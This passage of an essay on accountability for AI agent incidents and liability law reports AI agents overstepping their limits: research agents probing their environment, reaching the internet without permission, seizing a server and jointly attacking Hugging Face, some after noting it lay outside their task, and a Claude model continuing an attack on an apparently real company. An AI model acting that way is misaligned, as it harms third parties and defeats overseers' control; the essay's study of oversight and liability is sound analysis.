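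| Whoever chose which tests to monitor | Left these tests without a safeguard | Could have known that the usual protections were off | Extend the existing monitoring | OpenAI as a company | Monitoring of all such tests of its strongest models |
| Anthropic | Ran tests without checking the connection | Unaware, but could have found out | Check access and read the records | Anthropic, in detail | A halt to cyber tests, more monitoring |
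| Irregular | Supplied an environment with internet access | Unaware, according to Anthropic | The same checks | Irregular, briefly | Repairs and public criticism |
| Meta | Tested a model with Irregular | Blames a misconfiguration | Check access independently | Meta, pointing to Irregular | No known penalty |
| Anthropic staff who let Claude Haiku try out web pages | Exposed real public forms to the model | Could have expected some forms to be live | Use copies of the pages | Anthropic, to the agencies | No known penalty |

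Outsiders can't name the people involved in most of these rows, but the companies probably can. OpenAI knows who was on call on 27 June, and Anthropic and Irregular presumably have the messages in which they misunderstood each other. This makes the cases look more like accountability gaps than responsibility gaps. That isn't certain, since everyone involved might have a good excuse, but nobody has had to give one to a body with the power to reject it.

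### The official inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, may become such a body. On 30 September it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) first reported that the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas in mid-October. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* says they asked for documents on the incidents and the companies' safeguards, along with marketing material.

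The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). As of early December, this was the latest known step. The agency also reportedly plans to send demands to other AI companies. If Irregular receives one, it will have to answer to the FTC, not only to its customers.

The FTC can demand documents that METR never had the chance to ask for, such as the instructions given to on-call staff. But consumer protection law doesn't fit the July attack well, because the model that led it was never on sale, the main victim was another company, and OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. The FTC might find it easier to show that a company's advertising exaggerated its safeguards than to judge the decision to restart a test. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on a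 White House task force that, in Engadget's view, seems more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulation.

The Senate's inquiry is less certain. In September, Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI (*OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Hawley is a Republican, and Democrats take control of both chambers and their subpoena power on 3 January 2027. Hendrix and Jackson are collecting lawmakers' plans for the new Congress in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026). Most of the plans they recorded in the last week of November concerned Nvidia and its chip exports, while others concerned surveillance contractors and Google's dealings with schools. The new majority could easily take up the agent incidents too, but they would have to compete with these plans for its attention.

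### Whether the agents' unpredictability leaves a separate gap

OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation. If nobody could have foreseen it, there would be a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense as well as any accountability gap, and even the best-equipped inquiry would find no one to blame for that part of the harm.

The excuse is somewhat convincing for what happened in May but much less so for July, because by then the agents had used a message board, reached the internet without permission and taken over one of OpenAI's servers. The company had also studied how models cheat on their tasks for about a decade. When it reviewed the records of one training run behind the research model, it found that the model had probed its surroundings increasingly often as training went on. The scale of the agents' cooperation may well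 have surprised everyone, but Thompson's standard requires only that a competent person should have expected mistakes of that *kind*.

The agents' motives are still in dispute. OpenAI says a main cause of the incident was agents looking online for solutions to their tasks. METR thinks the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked. Both agree that the agents misunderstood the scoring, so the attack could not have improved their results. All this would have been very hard to predict in detail. But the correct explanation would have made little difference to Hugging Face, and isolating the agents properly would have prevented the attack in either case.

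The excuse is even weaker for Anthropic's incidents. Its staff told Claude to break into a target, set no limits on where it could look, and wrongly assured it that everything it could reach was part of a simulation. Once the internet connection was open, an attack on a real company was foreseeable. Given signs that a target was real, Opus 4.7 carried on in all four of its runs, while the newest model stopped. A developer could not have known beforehand which reaction it would get, but on van de Poel and Sand's account, it is enough that the developer should have known the attack might continue.

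One could also ask whether the agents themselves are responsible. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and then took part anyway, while others declined to join. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped to investigate, thought the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious. It is unclear whether any of this amounts to moral agency. Even if it does, that would not much reduce the responsibility of the people involved, just as a manager who ignores warnings about an employee is still at fault when the employee knowingly does wrong. No institution can make an agent answer for what it did. OpenAI locked the research model away, but this protects others more than it punishes the model.

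### What the incidents show about competition

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic names competition as a cause in its report. The failures occurred inside single companies or between a company and its contractor, and rival companies' agents did not interact the way they did at the hospital. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about harm from the race as a whole.

Competition with other AI companies may have played a part. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after finding that agents had taken over a server, which seems hasty. Its first public statement said that its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity", so it was aware of a conflict between safety and speed. But companies restart work quickly for many reasons, and the report doesn't explain this decision. Naming competition as a reason would also have meant admitting that the company had hurried. To settle this, an inquiry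 would need to establish who set the testing schedule and whether they mentioned a rival's release date when setting it.

The clearest influence of one rival on another in these cases was beneficial. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure, stopped all its cyber tests the same day, and found break-ins that had gone unnoticed since April.

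## How courts assign liability when many contributed

If Hugging Face had sued OpenAI over the July attack, a court would have had to decide how much of the damage OpenAI should pay for, since flaws in JFrog's software and in Hugging Face's own systems also contributed. Courts often face this kind of decision and have sometimes made companies pay even though nobody could tell whose product did the harm. Responsibility gaps may still matter outside philosophy even when a company has to pay, because courts can have reasons for making it pay that have little to do with blame. It therefore matters what victims have to prove under each rule.

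### Who bears the loss when a company can't pay

Suppose the patients' families sue A, B and C, and a court finds all three liable for the deaths. Under joint and several liability, the families can collect the full amount from any one of the companies. If they collect it from B, B can demand contributions from A and C, but B bears the loss if C is bankrupt. Under several liability, also called proportionate liability, each company pays only its own share, so the families don't receive C's share if C is bankrupt.

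The families would usually have to prove first that each company was negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care, and that its negligence helped to cause the deaths. Under strict liability they don't have to prove negligence, because a manufacturer owes compensation for a defective product however careful it was. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the Supreme Court of California gave several reasons for this rule, including that manufacturers can anticipate hazards better than the public can, and that they can insure against them and spread the cost among their customers. These reasons apply to A even if its managers did nothing wrong. If a court treated A's agent as a defective product, A might have to pay even though it had run every test its policy required.

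Courts have also relaxed the requirement to prove causation. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward another man, and a shot hit him in the eye, but nobody could find out which hunter had fired it. The court held both liable for the whole injury unless one could prove that the shot wasn't his, because otherwise both might escape liability and the victim would get nothing. This made one hunter liable for an injury he had not caused, whereas A and B both caused the harm on the night when both their agents deleted the records.

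### Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories

Judith Sindell alleged that her malignant bladder tumour came from DES, a synthetic hormone her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent a miscarriage. The cancers associated with DES take at least ten years to appear, and by then neither she nor the drug companies could tell who had made her mother's pills. About 200 companies had made DES, all from the same formula. She sued eleven of them, and five were involved in the appeal.

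The Supreme Court of California, in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), let her case go ahead by four votes to three. The judges were ruling only on whether her complaint stated a valid claim, so nobody had yet proved that the companies were negligent. They first rejected three arguments for making the companies liable:

- **The rule about the hunters.** Both hunters were in court, so the one who fired the shot could not escape. Here the company that made the pills might not be among the five.
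- **Concert of action.** People who knowingly help or encourage one another to do wrong can all be liable, and an earlier court had applied this to a participant in a drag race. But the drug companies had only relied on one another's tests and copied one another's marketing. The judges considered this normal in business, and thought that punishing it would make almost any manufacturer liable for its whole industry's defects.
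- **Industry-wide liability.** In a 1972 case, 13 children had been hurt by exploding blasting caps. The six defendants made up nearly the whole American industry and had left some of their safety work to a trade association, so the court found that they could be treated as controlling the risk jointly. The California judges would not extend this to 200 companies whose safety standards came largely from the government.

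The majority then created a new rule, market-share liability. If a victim sues the makers of a "substantial" share of the drug, each must pay a percentage of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless it can prove that it did not make the pills that caused the injury. One company had already left the case by showing that it began making DES only after Sindell was born.

This rule makes more sense across many cases than in any single one. Suppose a company sold 10% of the drug, and 1,000 women each suffered $1 million of harm. If the company pays each woman $100,000, it pays $100 million altogether. It would have paid the same amount if it had compensated, in full, only the 100 women its pills injured.

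Justice Richardson objected in dissent that a company might have to pay even though it had most likely played no part in the plaintiff's injury. He is right about the individual case, since in the example there is a 90% chance that the company did not injure a given woman it pays. The majority thought it fairer for negligent companies to bear the loss than for an innocent victim to bear it, and pointed out that the companies had helped make proof impossible by selling a drug with such delayed effects. Richardson also complained that nobody had defined a "substantial" share.

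In *Brown*, the Supreme Court of California decided that market-share liability is several only, meaning each company owes only its own share of the damages. If the companies in court made 90% of the drug, the victim recovers at most 90% of her damages. The judges rejected joint liability because a company with a tiny market share might have to pay the other companies' shares too. They also refused to increase each share until the victim was fully compensated, since each company would then pay for more harm than its own pills had caused.

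### Applying these rules to AI developers

Market-share liability fits AI badly because frontier models are not made from one formula. Suppose a criminal uses one of five chatbots to design a weapon and destroys his computer before anyone can find out which. Dividing the damages in proportion to sales would charge a developer with strict safeguards as much per customer as a developer with none. In the hospital case, the rule would be unnecessary because the network logs record what each agent did. The rule also doesn't cover the pressure that A put on B, which is a separate issue from whose product caused the injury.

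Concert of action seems a poor fit, because A neither agreed with B to cut the tests nor helped B to do so. Developers are often described as racing, but drivers in a drag race take part in one activity together. In *Sindell*, the Supreme Court of California doubted that a company could be liable even for encouraging another to *omit* something, such as adequate testing.

The blasting-cap case is a closer match. The court thought its rule could be fair for an industry of five or ten producers, and there are roughly that many leading frontier developers. Several belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Exchanging information through the Forum probably isn't enough to show that they jointly control a risk, but victims would have a better argument if the developers let the Forum set their safety tests and the tests left out an obvious danger. A company's lawyers might therefore advise it to stay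 out of joint safety work. That would be a bad outcome, because the hospital needed developers to cooperate on tests.

### Small shares of a large harm

Each DES injury presumably came from one company's pills, or at most a few companies', whereas every large emitter of greenhouse gases contributes to the same warming. Climate cases are therefore a useful test of the excuse that one contributor's share is too small to matter.

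Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide, sued the German energy company RWE in 2015. He feared that melting glaciers would make a lake above his town burst its banks and flood his house. RWE was responsible for about 0.38% of the world's industrial emissions, so he asked it to pay 0.38% of the cost of protective measures, or roughly €17,000. The regional court in Essen dismissed the claim in 2016. The law firm Ashurst reports that the court found no causation because the danger would remain even without RWE's emissions.

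The higher court in Hamm rejected this reasoning in May 2025. As the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2025) explains, the judges found that every emission contributes to the risk, so the risk would be slightly lower without RWE's. They also rejected the argument that RWE's 0.38% share was too small to count. Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims* likens their approach to comparing a drop in the ocean with the other drops rather than with the whole ocean. By one estimate RWE ranks 42nd among the world's largest corporate emitters, so its contribution is large by that standard. *Haftung für globale Emissionen?*, a briefing by the German parliament's research service, notes that RWE's share is even smaller, 0.24%, if one counts all carbon dioxide emissions.

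The court also rejected RWE's other defences. The judges held that a company of its size had to keep up with science, and could have known since the mid-1960s that burning coal might melt glaciers. They held that official permits did not protect it, because liability under this part of German property law depends on the harm, not on whether the conduct was lawful. Lliuya still lost, because the court's experts put the chance of a flood endangering his house within 30 years at about 1%, which the judges considered too low to count as an imminent threat.

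The ruling helps victims in one respect, because a company may have to help pay for prevention before any damage occurs. EAPIL's *The Regional Court of Hamm Rules on Saul Luciano Lliuya v. RWE* (2025), which translates part of the court's press release, adds that if a polluter refuses to act, judges could order it to bear a proportionate share of the future costs. But the ruling would do little for people who fear an unlikely AI catastrophe. If a 1% chance of losing a house is too small to justify a claim, then a 1% chance of losing it to an AI accident that destroys the whole city is presumably too small as well.

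In July 2025, the International Court of Justice addressed damage with many contributors in an advisory opinion on states' duties to protect the climate. It said that a state can't escape its duty to make reparation merely because others also contributed, and that an injured state may sue one contributor without suing the others. To receive compensation, the injured state must show a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the other state's wrongful act and its own damage. The judges rejected some governments' argument that they should presume this link, and others' argument that nobody could prove which state caused which damage. They said the link was harder to show than for local pollution, but not impossible.

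The judges said the wrongful act is a state's breach of its duties, such as failing to regulate its companies properly, not the emissions themselves. They added that a state can be responsible for a breach that causes no damage, since causation matters only for reparation. Their opinion is advisory, so it did not order any government to pay.

### When another seller would take over

A central issue in *Milieudefensie v. Shell* was whether other companies would sell the fuel that Shell stopped selling. In 2021 a lower court ordered Shell to reduce its emissions, including those from the fuel its customers burn, by 45% by 2030. In November 2024 the Hague Court of Appeal agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions but overturned the order. Shell could have met the target for customers' emissions by no longer reselling fuel bought from other producers. Other companies would then have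 sold the same fuel, and the judges were not convinced that total emissions would fall.

This resembles Parfit's later view of whether A should withdraw. The judges were deciding whether to order a future reduction, so their reasoning leaves open whether Shell contributed to the warming caused by fuel it had already sold. The argument also does not transfer easily to frontier developers, because their agents differ from one another much more than two companies' petrol does.

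Both RWE and Shell could say that their own conduct made little difference, RWE because its share was small and Shell because other sellers could replace it. These arguments differ because a small contribution still adds to the danger unless another seller would fully replace it. A developer that says "we are only one of five" therefore has a weaker defence than one that can prove a rival was ready to sell the same product on the same day.

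### Harms that several states cause together

*Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont et al., 2020) observes that several states often contribute to a single, indivisible injury. Nollkaemper had earlier applied Thompson's idea of many hands to such cases in *Political Economy and the Responsibility of States* (2016). He identifies three gaps: each state may fall short of the legal conditions for responsibility, no court may have power over all the states involved, or outsiders may be unable to find out which state did what.

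His example of the first gap is a Turkish man whom Denmark and Turkey prosecuted in turn for crimes committed in Denmark. The proceedings took more than eight and a half years. The European Court of Human Rights said the two countries were jointly responsible for the length but found that neither had violated the man's right to a trial within a reasonable time, because the delays came from their system of mutual assistance. In another case, Saddam Hussein sued 21 states over his arrest and trial. The court held that the states were not responsible simply for belonging to a coalition with the United States, which had carried out the actions he complained about.

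Each state could point to another's role. Anthropic and Irregular were in a similar position, since each could have checked the internet connection and neither did. But the two companies could have been sued under ordinary negligence law, which has rules for several wrongdoers, while Nollkaemper thinks international law had almost none. The International Court of Justice was more optimistic in 2025, though it left the difficult questions of proof to later cases.

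Nollkaemper is also cautious about joint and several liability. States might refuse to cooperate on fisheries or pollution if joining meant they could owe compensation for everyone's failures. He admits that nobody knows how often states reason this way. But when no state can be made to pay, the victims bear the loss and each state has less reason to do its part. Frontier developers deciding whether to run joint tests could face a similar choice. A legislature could ease that worry by making each developer liable only for its own part of the work.

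### Making rivals share an unpaid bill

None of these rules helps much if the company that caused a disaster can't pay for it. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and by one estimate the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) argues that developers take too little care partly because they can't lose more than they own. It proposes that when one developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay the full damages, the other frontier developers pay the rest.

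Each developer would pay in proportion to the risk it poses, according to a formula that might include its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. American states already run similar schemes for insurance companies. If an insurer fails, its customers can claim from a fund that other insurers pay into. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman stresses that developers who may have to pay for their rivals' disasters have a reason to watch those rivals, share safety tools with them and press them to accept outside audits.

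The strength of this reason depends on the figures. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that A causes $10 billion of harm and can pay only $1 billion, and that four rivals would divide the rest equally. B's share would be $2.25 billion, for an expected cost of $22.5 million a year. B might well spend some of that on checking A's tests. It would be less likely to give up a profitable product, because A would have to be far more dangerous before B's expected share outweighed the profits. The incentive grows with the size of the catastrophe, but only until B's share exceeds what B can pay.

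One objection is that a company will take more risks if its rivals pay for part of the damage it causes. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the rivals pay only after the responsible company has spent everything it can. But he worries that this could bankrupt a company with valuable safety expertise and leave its models to a less careful owner. He suggests that the scheme could instead start once damages exceed a fixed sum, and treat the rivals' payments as loans to the company.

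The scheme could also encourage collusion. Developers that meet to discuss one another's safety could also share prices and product plans. Friedman thinks that genuine safety agreements would probably survive antitrust law, and suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. But rivals who would share the damages also have a reason to hide evidence from the victims, and an exemption would not change that. One developer might press another to be more careful before an accident, then help it deny responsibility afterwards. The scheme would therefore need outside investigators at least as much as the present system does.

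Careful companies could object to paying for reckless ones. Basing the shares on risk answers this objection only if the formula measures risk well. Computing power and revenue mostly measure size, so a large company with excellent safeguards could owe more than a small one with none. A careful company also can't inspect a rival that refuses, and it would be unfair to charge the careful company for dangers it couldn't have discovered.

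Friedman acknowledges that his scheme depends on courts first finding someone liable. If victims can't prove their case against A, its rivals owe nothing either. Some harms are also too large for any fund to cover, and compensation would be impossible after a disaster that killed everyone. If a catastrophe did $1 trillion of damage and all the developers together could pay $300 billion, victims would recover at most 30% of their losses.

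### Dividing $10 billion of harm

Suppose developers A, B, C and D together cause $10 billion of harm, and a court sets their shares at 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. A owes $4 billion but can pay only $1 billion. The others can pay whatever they owe. A fifth developer, E, played no part in the harm but belongs to the shared residual liability scheme. Under joint and several liability, B, C and D divide A's unpaid $3 billion in proportion to their own shares. Under shared residual liability, B, C, D and E are rated equally risky under the scheme's formula, so each pays a quarter of the $3 billion.

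| Billions of dollars | Share of the harm | Several | Joint and several | Shared residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pays | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B pays | 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 3.75 |
| C pays | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.75 |
| D pays | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| E pays | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Victims recover | 10 | 7 | 10 | 10 |

Several liability leaves the victims $3 billion short. Market-share liability would give the same result if the four companies had sold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a product and nobody knew whose product had caused the harm. The victims recover everything under the other two rules. Joint and several liability is harder on B than the table suggests, because the victims could collect up to $9 billion from B alone and leave B to recover C's and D's shares from them. Under shared residual liability, B and C pay less because E also contributes. D pays slightly more than under joint and several liability,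 because the formula treats D as just as risky as the others although it caused the least harm.

If A had caused all the harm alone, joint and several liability would not help the victims, who would recover $1 billion because A would be the only company liable. Under shared residual liability, B, C, D and E would each pay $2.25 billion, and the victims would recover the full $10 billion.

### Paying and being to blame

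In that last case, most of the money comes from companies that did nothing to cause the harm. This may be a good way to protect victims, but E's payment doesn't show that E was to blame. The payments close a gap in liability but leave open who was at fault. Conversely, a developer that cuts its tests and happens to have no accident owes nobody compensation, though its managers may be just as much at fault as those at a developer whose agent killed someone.

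Legal findings are better evidence of blame when a victim has to prove negligence. If a court found that B had cut tests that any careful company would have run, B would have trouble claiming that it did nothing wrong. But the court could find B negligent as a company without deciding which manager made the decision, what that person knew or how much pressure they were under. A settlement might not establish that B was negligent.

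This difference mattered in *Brown*, where the women also accused the drug companies of fraud. Fraud requires proof that a company knew its statements were false or intended to deceive, and the Supreme Court of California held that the women could not bring this claim under market-share liability. A company's sales figures can determine how much it owes, but they don't show what its managers knew. To find out whether B's managers deserve blame for the deaths at the hospital, someone would still have to read the test plan and question the people who shortened it.

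## Designing accountability for rival developers

Questioning the managers who shortened B's tests could show who was to blame, but Thompson thinks it is more important for an inquiry to find faults in the organisation. If the managers made their mistake partly because of how B is organised, their successors will probably repeat it. He therefore wants named people to have the job of monitoring and correcting the structure in which others act, which he calls design responsibility.

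### From an inquiry to an overseer

Thompson's proposal has three steps:

1. An independent body investigates the failure. It finds out who made each decision, or failed to make it, and what realistic alternatives they had.
2. The investigators separate personal errors from structural defects. If B's managers ignored a company rule that required twelve weeks of testing, that was their own error. If B let its sales department set the testing schedule, the next managers would be under the same pressure.
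3. Overseers take up their posts. They must watch the structure from then on, and change it or recommend changes.

The overseers have to be named before the next failure. An inquiry that looks only for the people who designed a faulty organisation tends to run into the problem of many hands again, because many people shaped the organisation over the years and some have left. If an overseer was named in advance and the structure fails again because the overseer did nothing, everyone knows whom to blame, however many other people contributed.

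This could close a responsibility gap, not just find someone at fault for a small part of the disaster. Thompson holds that people who have the knowledge and power to correct a harmful structure, but fail to do so, may be responsible for the resulting harm, even on a large scale. If an official had the job of making sure that different companies' agents work safely together and neglected it, she could be to blame for the patients' deaths at the hospital. That is a lot of blame for one person's neglect, but unlike B's engineer, she would have accepted a job that she knew existed to prevent such deaths.

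Thompson requires overseers to be independent and knowledgeable, which matches his volitional criterion for individuals. An overseer who needs the company's approval is under a kind of compulsion, and one who doesn't understand the company acts in ignorance. The two requirements conflict because people usually learn how an organisation really works by spending years in it, and they keep learning from the friends they made there.

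### What three inquiries found

The 9/11 Commission shows what is lost when an inquiry avoids the first step. Its ten members came from both political parties, and a co-chair later explained that a list of bad actors "would have blown the commission apart". The commissioners instead blamed general faults, most famously a "failure of imagination". They wrote that information "was not shared" but didn't identify who should have shared it.

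Thompson's objection is mainly practical. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism adviser, had less access to the president under George W. Bush than under Bill Clinton, and he accused senior officials of not taking the terrorist threat seriously. If he was right, those officials may have neglected their duties, or the White House may have organised his office badly. Nobody can choose the right remedy without knowing which it was. An inquiry need not publish names for this purpose, but its members must know who decided what. A blameless review inside a company can therefore help redesign jobs, provided the reviewers trace each decision to the person who made it.

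The 9/11 Commission recommended creating a director of national intelligence, a new post with definite duties. But according to Thompson, the director never received the authority over budgets and staff that the job required. Having an overseer without powers may be worse than having none, because the public will assume that somebody is in charge.

President Obama's commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill did better, largely because most of its members were independent experts. They traced the blowout to a series of "identifiable mistakes" by three companies. For example, managers had approved riskier pipes than BP's own standards called for, and workers on the rig didn't know who was in charge when it exploded. The commissioners also criticised the agency that regulated offshore drilling, which had the conflicting tasks of promoting drilling and keeping it safe. Some of its officials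 were corrupt, but Thompson thinks the agency would probably have put promotion ahead of safety even if they hadn't been. The government later split the agency into three parts.

Thompson draws two lessons from this case. One is to give conflicting tasks to different bodies. The other is to add a body whose members see things differently from the experts, because people who know enough to regulate an industry usually share the background of those who run it. The commission suggested a citizens' advisory council for oil drilling. An earlier federal panel had recommended that such councils have ten to twenty members and include ordinary local residents.

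His third case is the financial crisis that began in 2007. The official inquiry blamed so many people and institutions that its dissenting members complained, "When everything is important, nothing is". Thompson focuses on the credit rating agencies, which told investors how risky a security was. The banks that sold the securities chose and paid the agencies, and an agency that refused to give a good rating was likely to lose the client. Rating these securities brought in nearly half of Moody's revenue in the year before the collapse. The agencies gave their highest rating to some of the riskiest securities, though some of their analysts knew these were nearly worthless. The structural defect was the payment arrangement, and replacing a few dishonest analysts would not have corrected it.

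### Who oversees the overseers

Any overseer could fail too, so each may seem to need another above it. Thompson calls this a regress with no logical end. He also points out that each new level tends to repeat the work of the one below, which brings back the problem of many hands.

Horizontal oversight avoids adding levels by having two or more bodies of equal rank watch the same industry from different points of view, as a drilling regulator and a citizens' council would. The bodies may disagree or duplicate each other's work, so Thompson recommends that they consult regularly and have a rule about which takes priority in a conflict.

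Vertical oversight puts one body above another. Thompson accepts it where the higher body does a different job from the lower one. For example, a board that chooses rating agencies and maintains standards for them, but never rates a security itself, doesn't repeat their work. Its members are few enough to identify, and they leave a record of which agencies they chose and why.

This doesn't quite end the regress, because somebody still has to appoint the board and dismiss members who do nothing. But it makes oversight at the top much easier, since a legislator who can't judge whether a rating is correct can still read a list of appointments and ask why an agency with a bad record keeps getting work.

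### Evaluators chosen by the developer

AI developers that hire their own evaluators have the same kind of power over them that the banks had over the rating agencies. There are few frontier developers, so an evaluator that loses one loses a large part of its market. Irregular let its customers speak first about the break-ins, and even METR, which took no payment, worried about discouraging companies from allowing outside investigations.

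An AI evaluator may have even less influence than a rating agency did, because banks found it hard to sell these securities without a good rating, whereas a developer can often release a model without anyone's approval. But a bank could pass its losses to the buyers of a bad security, while a developer usually keeps running its own models and will suffer if they break into a computer they shouldn't. Developers therefore have a better reason than banks did to want honest evaluations, at least about dangers to themselves.

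Letting developers choose their own evaluators can help unsafe models pass, even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model is unsafe, and each of five evaluators has an independent 30% chance of missing the danger. If someone else assigns a single evaluator, the model has a 30% chance of passing. If the developer can try all five in turn and publish only a favourable report, the model fails only if all five notice the danger, so its chance of passing is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83.2%.

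Thompson's remedy for the rating agencies was an independent board that would assign an agency to each new issue of certain bonds. The banks would still pay the assigned agency, whether or not they liked its rating. The US Senate adopted this as an amendment to the Dodd-Frank bill in 2010, but Congress left it out of the final law. An AI version of the board would assign an evaluator to each new frontier model and bill the developer. To get more work, evaluators would then have to impress the board rather than the developer.

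The board was supposed to choose agencies by their competence and performance. Choosing AI evaluators this way would be harder. Bonds default often enough to expose a bad rater eventually, but an evaluator that approved every model might look accurate for years, because catastrophes are rare. The board could plant known faults in test models and count how many each evaluator finds. It would also need access to the evaluators' methods. A 2006 law gave the regulator more authority over rating agencies but barred it from examining the substance of the ratings or the procedures behind them. Thompson takes the agencies' support for that law as a sign that it did not address the conflict of interest.

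Deciding who sits on the board is also difficult. Thompson describes members drawn from investors and others in the industry. Investors were the people a false rating would hurt, so a board for AI would include hospitals, other customers and members of the public, along with people who understand the technology. If developers held most of the seats, they would still be choosing their own evaluators.

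### Virtue, fair procedures and institutions

*Risk and Responsibility* (van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist, 2013) describes changing the structure as institutional design and lists it with two other remedies for the problem of many hands: virtue and a fair procedure for distributing responsibility.

The safety engineer at A shows virtue when she asks, without being told to, about rivals' agents. People like her may notice dangers that no job description covers. But van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist admit that it is less clear whether virtue helps when people can hide behind a collective. They also cite the philosopher Larry May's view that a group shapes its members' beliefs and can encourage or obstruct virtue. If A promotes only the staff who meet deadlines, its engineers will learn not to ask. And if her question delays A's product by a month, A may lose customers to a rival whose engineers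 didn't ask.

A fair procedure for dividing up duties is meant to help people who disagree about what responsibility is. The philosopher Neelke Doorn applied John Rawls's political theory to research networks, in which nobody is in charge and tasks are often unclear. Participants can accept the result without sharing a theory of responsibility, as long as they each agree, for their own reasons, that the procedure is fair. Frontier developers have no common boss either, so the idea seems to suit them.

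The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that people who disagree about what makes a distribution fair can settle the matter by agreeing on a procedure. They may disagree about the procedure for the same reasons, and the views they do share may not settle the question. For instance, when companies decide how to divide the cost of joint tests, a large developer might accept one vote per company only if costs are split equally, while a small one might want costs to depend on revenue. Each could defend its position as fair, and each would favour a procedure likely to produce the result it wants.

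This is a good objection to relying on agreement alone, but it has less force where the stakes are small or nobody knows in advance who will benefit. For example, developers could take turns running the joint test without agreeing on anything deeper. Taking turns wouldn't settle how much profit each should give up for safety, though. Somebody with authority over all of them would probably have to decide that, and the losers would have to accept a procedure they considered unfair.

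### Testing the current laws and promises

One can fairly easily tell whether an arrangement amounts to design responsibility by asking whether a particular person has the duty, whether the overseer is independent, whether neglecting the duty has any consequence, and whether the duty covers what happens *between* companies.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the most specific about who does what. Companies that sign it commit themselves to assigning responsibility for the most serious risks at every level, and to giving the people they choose enough resources. They must cover four roles:

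- **Oversight:** a committee of the board, for instance, supervises how the company manages these risks.
- **Ownership:** executives who run activities such as research or product development manage the risks those activities create.
- **Support and monitoring:** an executive such as a chief risk officer helps to manage the risks and checks on the work. This person should not also run the activities that create them.
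- **Assurance:** internal auditors, or outside ones where appropriate, tell the board whether the arrangements are adequate.

Keeping the chief risk officer out of product development avoids the conflict that ruined the drilling regulator. If B had filled these roles, investigators would also know whom to ask about the shortened tests. But the company fills the roles itself, and none of them covers its rivals. The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025, but signing is a way for companies to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act is binding and allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

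American state laws concentrate on disclosure. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must describe their internal governance and how they use outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require them to hire an auditor. It protects employees who report serious dangers, which may help people act on the virtue that van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist describe. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty per violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any of them.

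Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the definition of such an incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt, would count only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The office must anonymize and combine information from different incidents in its annual public reports. Like the 9/11 Commission's report, these could describe failures without connecting them to anyone's decisions.

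New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. The office is closer to Thompson's proposal, because officials whose main job is to watch frontier developers will find it harder to dismiss an obvious problem as somebody else's concern.

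Two Californian bills from 2025 deal with the overseers. The spring 2025 version of SB 813 proposed that the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. A developer with a certified model would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage. If developers could choose among these bodies, each body would have a reason to be lenient, and the legal defence would make a lenient certificate valuable. A similar arrangement failed with the rating agencies, though under SB 813 the attorney general could withdraw approval from a careless certifier. AB 1405, as proposed in 2025, would require AI auditors to register with a state agency and let people report their misconduct. A register helps to identify bad auditors, but it doesn't stop a developer from choosing the most lenient one.

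### The White House accord and the evaluator pledges

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists four layers of control: technical safeguards, an internal team to check that they work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

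These are sensible layers, and the board committee gives a few identifiable directors a duty they can neglect or fulfil. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories did not establish a common government-appointed auditor or agree on a single testing method. Each company apparently picks its own auditor. The accord is voluntary, and Trump described it as "morally binding", though the signatories said it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

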